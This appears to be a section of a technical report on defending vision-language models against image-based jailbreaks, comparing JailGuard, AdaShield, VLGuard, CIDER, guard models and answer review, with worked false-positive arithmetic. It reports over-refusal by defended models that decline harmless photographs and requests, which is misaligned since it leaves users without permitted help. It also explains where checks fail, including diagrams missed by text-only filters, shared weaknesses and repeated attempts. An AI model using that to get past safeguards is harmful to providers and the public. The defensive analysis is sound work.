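A pharmacy leaflet describes overdoses, a bank's warning explains how fraudsters operate, and a history book may reproduce propaganda. OCR reads such pages well, but their words overlap with those of an attack. The typed question often distinguishes the two, since "Translate this leaflet" is a different request from "Give me the missing steps" even if the transcript is the same. But users also upload pages with no question, or with one as vague as "Explain this".

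Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose, as in the watermark example, that 1,000 of 1,000,000 uploads are attacks, all containing plain writing. A check that misses 9% of the attacks catches 910. If it also flags 1% of the harmless uploads, it raises 9,990 false alarms, and about 8% of its flags are correct. At a false positive rate of 5%, fewer than 2% are correct.

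The false positive rate will differ between services. One that mostly receives holiday photographs has little writing to misjudge, while one used by pharmacists or fraud investigators regularly receives pages about harmful subjects. A provider should measure the rate on its own users' documents, including the questions typed with them, before it lets the check block anything.

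## Combining the checks with other defences

OCR finds nothing in an image without text, and a watermark reveals little about what a user wants. Other defences change how the model responds, compare several of its answers, or check an answer before the user sees it. Researchers have tested most of these defences against generated attacks, though often using open models from 2023 and 2024.

Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *MMJ-Bench*, compared several defences under the same conditions. They sent 200 harmful requests to six open models using FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and HADES, then repeated the attacks with each defence in place. They used a trained classifier to judge the answers. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent, before and after adding each defence. The VLGuard row covers only four of the models.

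| Defence | What it does | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | HADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | Compares answers to altered copies | 25.1 → 12.0 | 22.2 → 11.7 | 26.4 → 15.5 |
| AdaShield, fixed | Adds a safety instruction | 25.1 → 3.1 | 22.2 → 3.5 | 26.4 → 7.2 |
| AdaShield, adaptive | Picks an instruction to suit the input | 25.1 → 0.9 | 22.2 → 2.0 | 26.4 → 2.8 |
| VLGuard | Trains the model on safe and unsafe examples | 31.3 → 8.5 | 25.3 → 7.5 | 27.0 → 2.9 |

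Some starting rates are low because the model misinterpreted the attack. MiniGPT-4, for example, treated FigStep as a request to draw a picture and replied that it couldn't. The reductions on LLaVA-1.5, where FigStep's starting rate was 50.5%, are therefore more informative than those on MiniGPT-4.

### Comparing answers to altered copies

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) relies on the idea that attacks are more fragile than ordinary inputs. It makes four to eight altered copies of an input, for instance by rotating the image, and sends each one to the target model. If the answers differ by more than a set threshold, it flags the input. A photograph of a bus timetable should produce much the same answer each time, whereas an attack may produce a refusal for one copy and the forbidden answer for another.

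This works only if the model refuses some of the copies. If the model reveals the film's ending every time, its answers are consistent and JailGuard lets the attack through. Weng and colleagues found that JailGuard detected 79.5% of FigStep attacks on Qwen-VL, but only 26.5% on LLaVA-1.5, which was far more vulnerable to most of the attacks they tried. Across the six models, it detected an average of 51% to 62% of generation-based attacks, depending on the attack, and 54% to 62% of gradient-based ones.

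JailGuard also takes eight to nine times the normal processing time, according to measurements in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024). On LLaVA-1.5, one answer took 53 seconds instead of 6. Running the copies in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

JailGuard also makes models less useful to harmless users. On MM-Vet, which tests ordinary skills with pictures on a scale from 0 to 1, the six models averaged 0.30 without JailGuard and 0.18 with it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report that JailGuard is 82.9% accurate on image inputs, which is too low for a check that refuses requests by itself.

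### Checking the image against the text

CIDER, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, looks for computed noise. It turns the typed request and the image into vectors and measures their similarity. It then removes noise from the image in stages and measures again. If $E_t$, $E_x$ and $E_d$ are the vectors of the text, the original image and a cleaned image, CIDER refuses the request when

$$\cos(E_t,E_x)-\cos(E_t,E_d)>\tau$$

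at any stage, where $\tau$ is a threshold. The reasoning is that a gradient-based attack hides some of the harmful request's meaning in the noise, so cleaning the image moves it away from the request.

CIDER detected about 80% of VisualAdv attacks and 94% of ImgJP attacks, and added only about one second per input. Xu and colleagues call its effect on other kinds of attack uncertain, and Weng and colleagues tested it only on gradient-based ones. It is likely to do little against generated images, because removing noise from a picture of a film poster doesn't change what the poster shows. Its comparison of image and text also doesn't assess whether the two together form a forbidden request.

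Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of clean images would pass, yet performance on MM-Vet fell by about 30%. They attribute the drop to refusing every flagged input. The calibration may also have contributed, because it paired clean photographs with harmful requests that were usually unrelated to them. Real users ask about what is in their picture, so even harmless cleaning can reduce the similarity between the image and the question. When the researchers passed on the cleaned image instead of refusing, ordinary performance recovered but most of the protection disappeared.

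### Protective prompts and safety training

AdaShield adds an instruction to the user's request, telling the model to examine the picture and the text, refuse if either is unsafe, and otherwise answer normally. The fixed version uses one hand-written instruction. For the adaptive version, a language model uses a small set of malicious examples to rewrite that instruction into a pool of instructions for different kinds of attack (*Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety*, 2025). AdaShield then picks the one that best suits the input. According to *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), AdaShield can skip the instruction when the input doesn't resemble the known attacks closely enough.

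The fixed version adds only a few sentences for the model to process, and the adaptive one also requires a similarity search. Neither requires access to the weights, so a company that rents a model from another provider can use them. Results vary between models. The fixed instruction cut HADES's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 42.5% to zero but raised it on Qwen-VL from 11% to 16%. The adaptive version reduced both to under 1% but halved LLaVA-1.5's score on MM-Vet. Skipping the instruction for ordinary requests avoids this loss, but the system may also skip it for an attack unlike those in the pool.

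Safety training changes the model. VLGuard is a set of images with safe and unsafe instructions, each with a suitable response. Weng and colleagues trained each model on it in less than two hours on two data-centre GPUs, and the trained models take no longer to answer. After training, all three generated attacks failed completely on two versions of LLaVA, but FigStep still succeeded on 33% of requests on Qwen-VL, down from 42%.

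A defence that works against these attacks may still fail when a picture and question are dangerous only in combination. On VLSBench, LLaVA-1.5 still gave mostly unsafe answers after safety training with images. A provider that trains a model on one family of attacks therefore needs to test it on another.

### Guard models and answer review

A guard model is a separate classifier that judges an input or an answer, so a provider can replace it without retraining the main model. In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) used ordinary language models as guards and gave them only the typed request, not the picture. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 26.2% of FigStep requests, but only 7.6% when its prompt named the kind of harm to look for.

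The method probably works less well than these results suggest. Guo and colleagues classify FigStep's instructions as harmful, so they apparently gave the guard the plain questions. In a real FigStep attack, the typed text is always the same harmless instruction. A service also wouldn't know in advance which kind of harm to name.

Adding a caption gave mixed results. On MM-SafetyBench images with writing, the failure rate fell from 77.7% to 38.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 87.6% to 86.7% for the much larger 70B version. The test counted only standard refusal phrases, so it may have missed some refusals.

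A guard that receives the picture could avoid some of these problems, but there is little evidence on how well current ones work. ShieldGemma 2, which classifies images, missed most of the wordless scenes in *Reading Scene States*. Neither Weng and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested a separate guard trained to assess the picture and question together, so a provider would have to measure how well such a guard handles generated attacks.

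Answer review avoids much of this difficulty because the reviewer can look for the film's ending in the answer, however the user asked for it. *Eyes Closed, Safety on* (2024) reports that vision-language models can still recognise unsafe answers even when an image has got past their refusal training. Its defence, ECSO, uses that ability and converts images to text. Azulay and colleagues found that a small separate classifier can also review answers.

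The service has to hold back at least part of the answer while the review runs. *Steering Away from Harm* (2024) argues that reviewing answers, preprocessing inputs and training against attacks often take too much computation for real services, and proposes adjusting the model's internal activity instead. This objection is strong for JailGuard, which runs the full model several times, but weaker for a small text classifier that runs once per answer.

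### Are these attacks easy to stop?

Guo and colleagues describe a paradox in which these attacks are easy to mount, yet simple defences seem to stop them almost completely. Six open models failed to refuse 32% to 66% of FigStep requests. But in the published results that Guo and colleagues collected, VLGuard cut FigStep's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 13B from 92.9% to zero, and AdaShield cut it on CogVLM from 85.2% to zero.

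Guo and colleagues suspect that much of the defences' success comes from refusing too often. Defended models frequently refused to describe harmless photographs. They also frequently refused to answer questions from MM-SafetyBench that had been reworded to remove the harmful content. Some of those questions made no sense without their original picture, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, so the photographs are the better evidence.

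They also blame the way researchers count successes. In one experiment, they told three models to answer each question and then add "I'm sorry". FigStep's measured success fell almost to zero because the test counted any answer containing that phrase as a refusal. Nearly every answer on MM-Vet also counted as a refusal, although InternVL2, one of the three models, lost only a little accuracy.

Faulty counting can't explain everything, because Weng and colleagues still found large reductions when they used a trained classifier instead of refusal phrases. The evidence of excessive refusal is stronger and includes newer tests. Two safety-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5, apparently from the VLGuard project, answered almost none of the harmless requests in MM-SafetyBench++. Zhang, He and colleagues found that AdaShield made Qwen2.5-VL refuse more harmless requests in at least one category.

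This seems to conflict with Weng and colleagues' finding that VLGuard left the average MM-Vet score practically unchanged. They had added 5,000 ordinary examples to the training data, which may have helped preserve the score. MM-Vet also contains few questions close to forbidden subjects. A model can read timetables as well as before and still refuse to explain legal ways to pay less tax, so a provider needs to test it on the harmless counterparts to detect such refusals.

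The first half of the paradox is also less true than it was. FigStep hardly ever works on GPT-5, though it still works on some other recent models. The old attacks are easy to stop if the defence can also refuse harmless requests on similar subjects. But a defender has to stop the attacks while still answering those requests, which is much harder.

### An order of checks

Chen, Li and colleagues recommend combining consistency checks on the input, review of the output, and safety training. Checks that need little compute can run on every input, while those that need more should run only on inputs that a lighter check has flagged.

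| Check | Runs on | What a flag should trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata and watermark | Every image | Pass, with a note in the log |
| OCR and a text classifier | Every image, with its question | Closer review |
| A stronger guard that reads picture and question | Flagged inputs | Refusal if it confirms the risk, otherwise pass |
| Answer review | Every answer | Refusal in place of the answer |
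| Search for related refused requests | Accounts with repeated flags | Account review by a person |

Safety training comes before all of these because it adds no computation per request. A protective prompt is best added to inputs under closer review, where it affects fewer ordinary users. CIDER, or a hardened encoder such as Sim-CLIP+, makes most sense for a provider whose model has public weights or is closely related to one that does.

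Running a check selectively can greatly reduce the number of model calls. With eight altered copies per input, JailGuard would need 8 million extra calls for 1 million inputs, but only 80,000 if it ran on just the 1% that an earlier check had flagged.

Providers should review an account only when its logs show a pattern, such as the series of related requests that an IDEATOR attack produces, because a single flag is weak evidence against someone whose normal work involves sensitive subjects.

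### An example with assumed numbers

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are attacks that would all obtain a harmful answer if not stopped. Half the attacks contain readable text. OCR screening catches 90% of that half and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. Answer review catches 80% of the remaining attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the remaining harmless inputs. For now, assume the service refuses everything either check flags.

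| | Attacks | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Total received | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| OCR screening stops | 450 | 9,990 |
| Answer review stops | 440 | 989 |
| Get through | 110 | 988,021 |

The two checks together stop 89% of the attacks. They also stop about 10,980 harmless inputs, or roughly 12 for every attack, and OCR screening causes 91% of those errors.

Closer review can remove most of these wrongful refusals. Suppose a stronger guard examines the 10,440 inputs that OCR flags, confirms 90% of the attacks and clears 95% of the harmless inputs. The service then refuses 405 attacks at this stage and releases 45 to answer review, which still catches 80% of them, or 36. In total, 119 attacks get through instead of 110, but the service stops about 1,500 harmless inputs instead of about 10,980. Most services should accept that exchange, unless the forbidden subject is so dangerous that nine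 more successful attacks matter more than 9,500 wrongful refusals.

The assumed 0.1% error rate for answer review may be optimistic. At 3.9%, the lowest rate in Mu's comparison of judges, answer review would stop about 38,600 harmless inputs in the original example. But Mu's harmless answers came from attempted jailbreaks and are harder to classify than ordinary answers, so a provider needs to measure the rate on its own traffic.

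### Why checks fail together

The example applies the same 80% catch rate to every attack that OCR screening misses. In practice, those attacks may be harder for answer review as well. The share that both checks miss is

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{OCR misses})\times P(\text{review misses}\mid\text{OCR misses})$$

The last term is the share of attacks missed by OCR that answer review also misses. If answer review catches 80% of attacks in a general sample but only 60% of those that get past OCR, 220 of the 1,000 attacks get through instead of the expected 110.

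Diagrams are one reason to expect such a difference. An input filter that reads only text may miss the danger in a VE-Safety diagram. The model's answer may then refer to "part 4" or "the left-hand valve", and these labels give a text classifier little information without the diagram.

Checks can also share a weakness because they depend on the same model. JailGuard, AdaShield and ECSO all rely on the target model to recognise a harmful request or answer. If the model fails to recognise a dangerous subject, querying it several times or adding a warning to the prompt may not help. A separate guard can repeat the error if it shares the target's underlying language model or training examples. Two checks that use different kinds of information, such as a transcript of the input and the text of the answer, are likely to share fewer weaknesses than two prompts to one model.

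Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. In the example, 11% of attacks get through. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would succeed at least once about 44% of the time ($1-0.89^5\approx0.44$). Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but the service still needs to connect attempts across conversations, which checks on a single input cannot do.

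A provider can measure how much the checks' errors overlap by running the same attacks and harmless counterparts through every check and recording each result separately, even when an earlier check would have stopped the input. Multiplying miss rates from separate studies would assume that the checks miss attacks independently, which is what needs to be tested.
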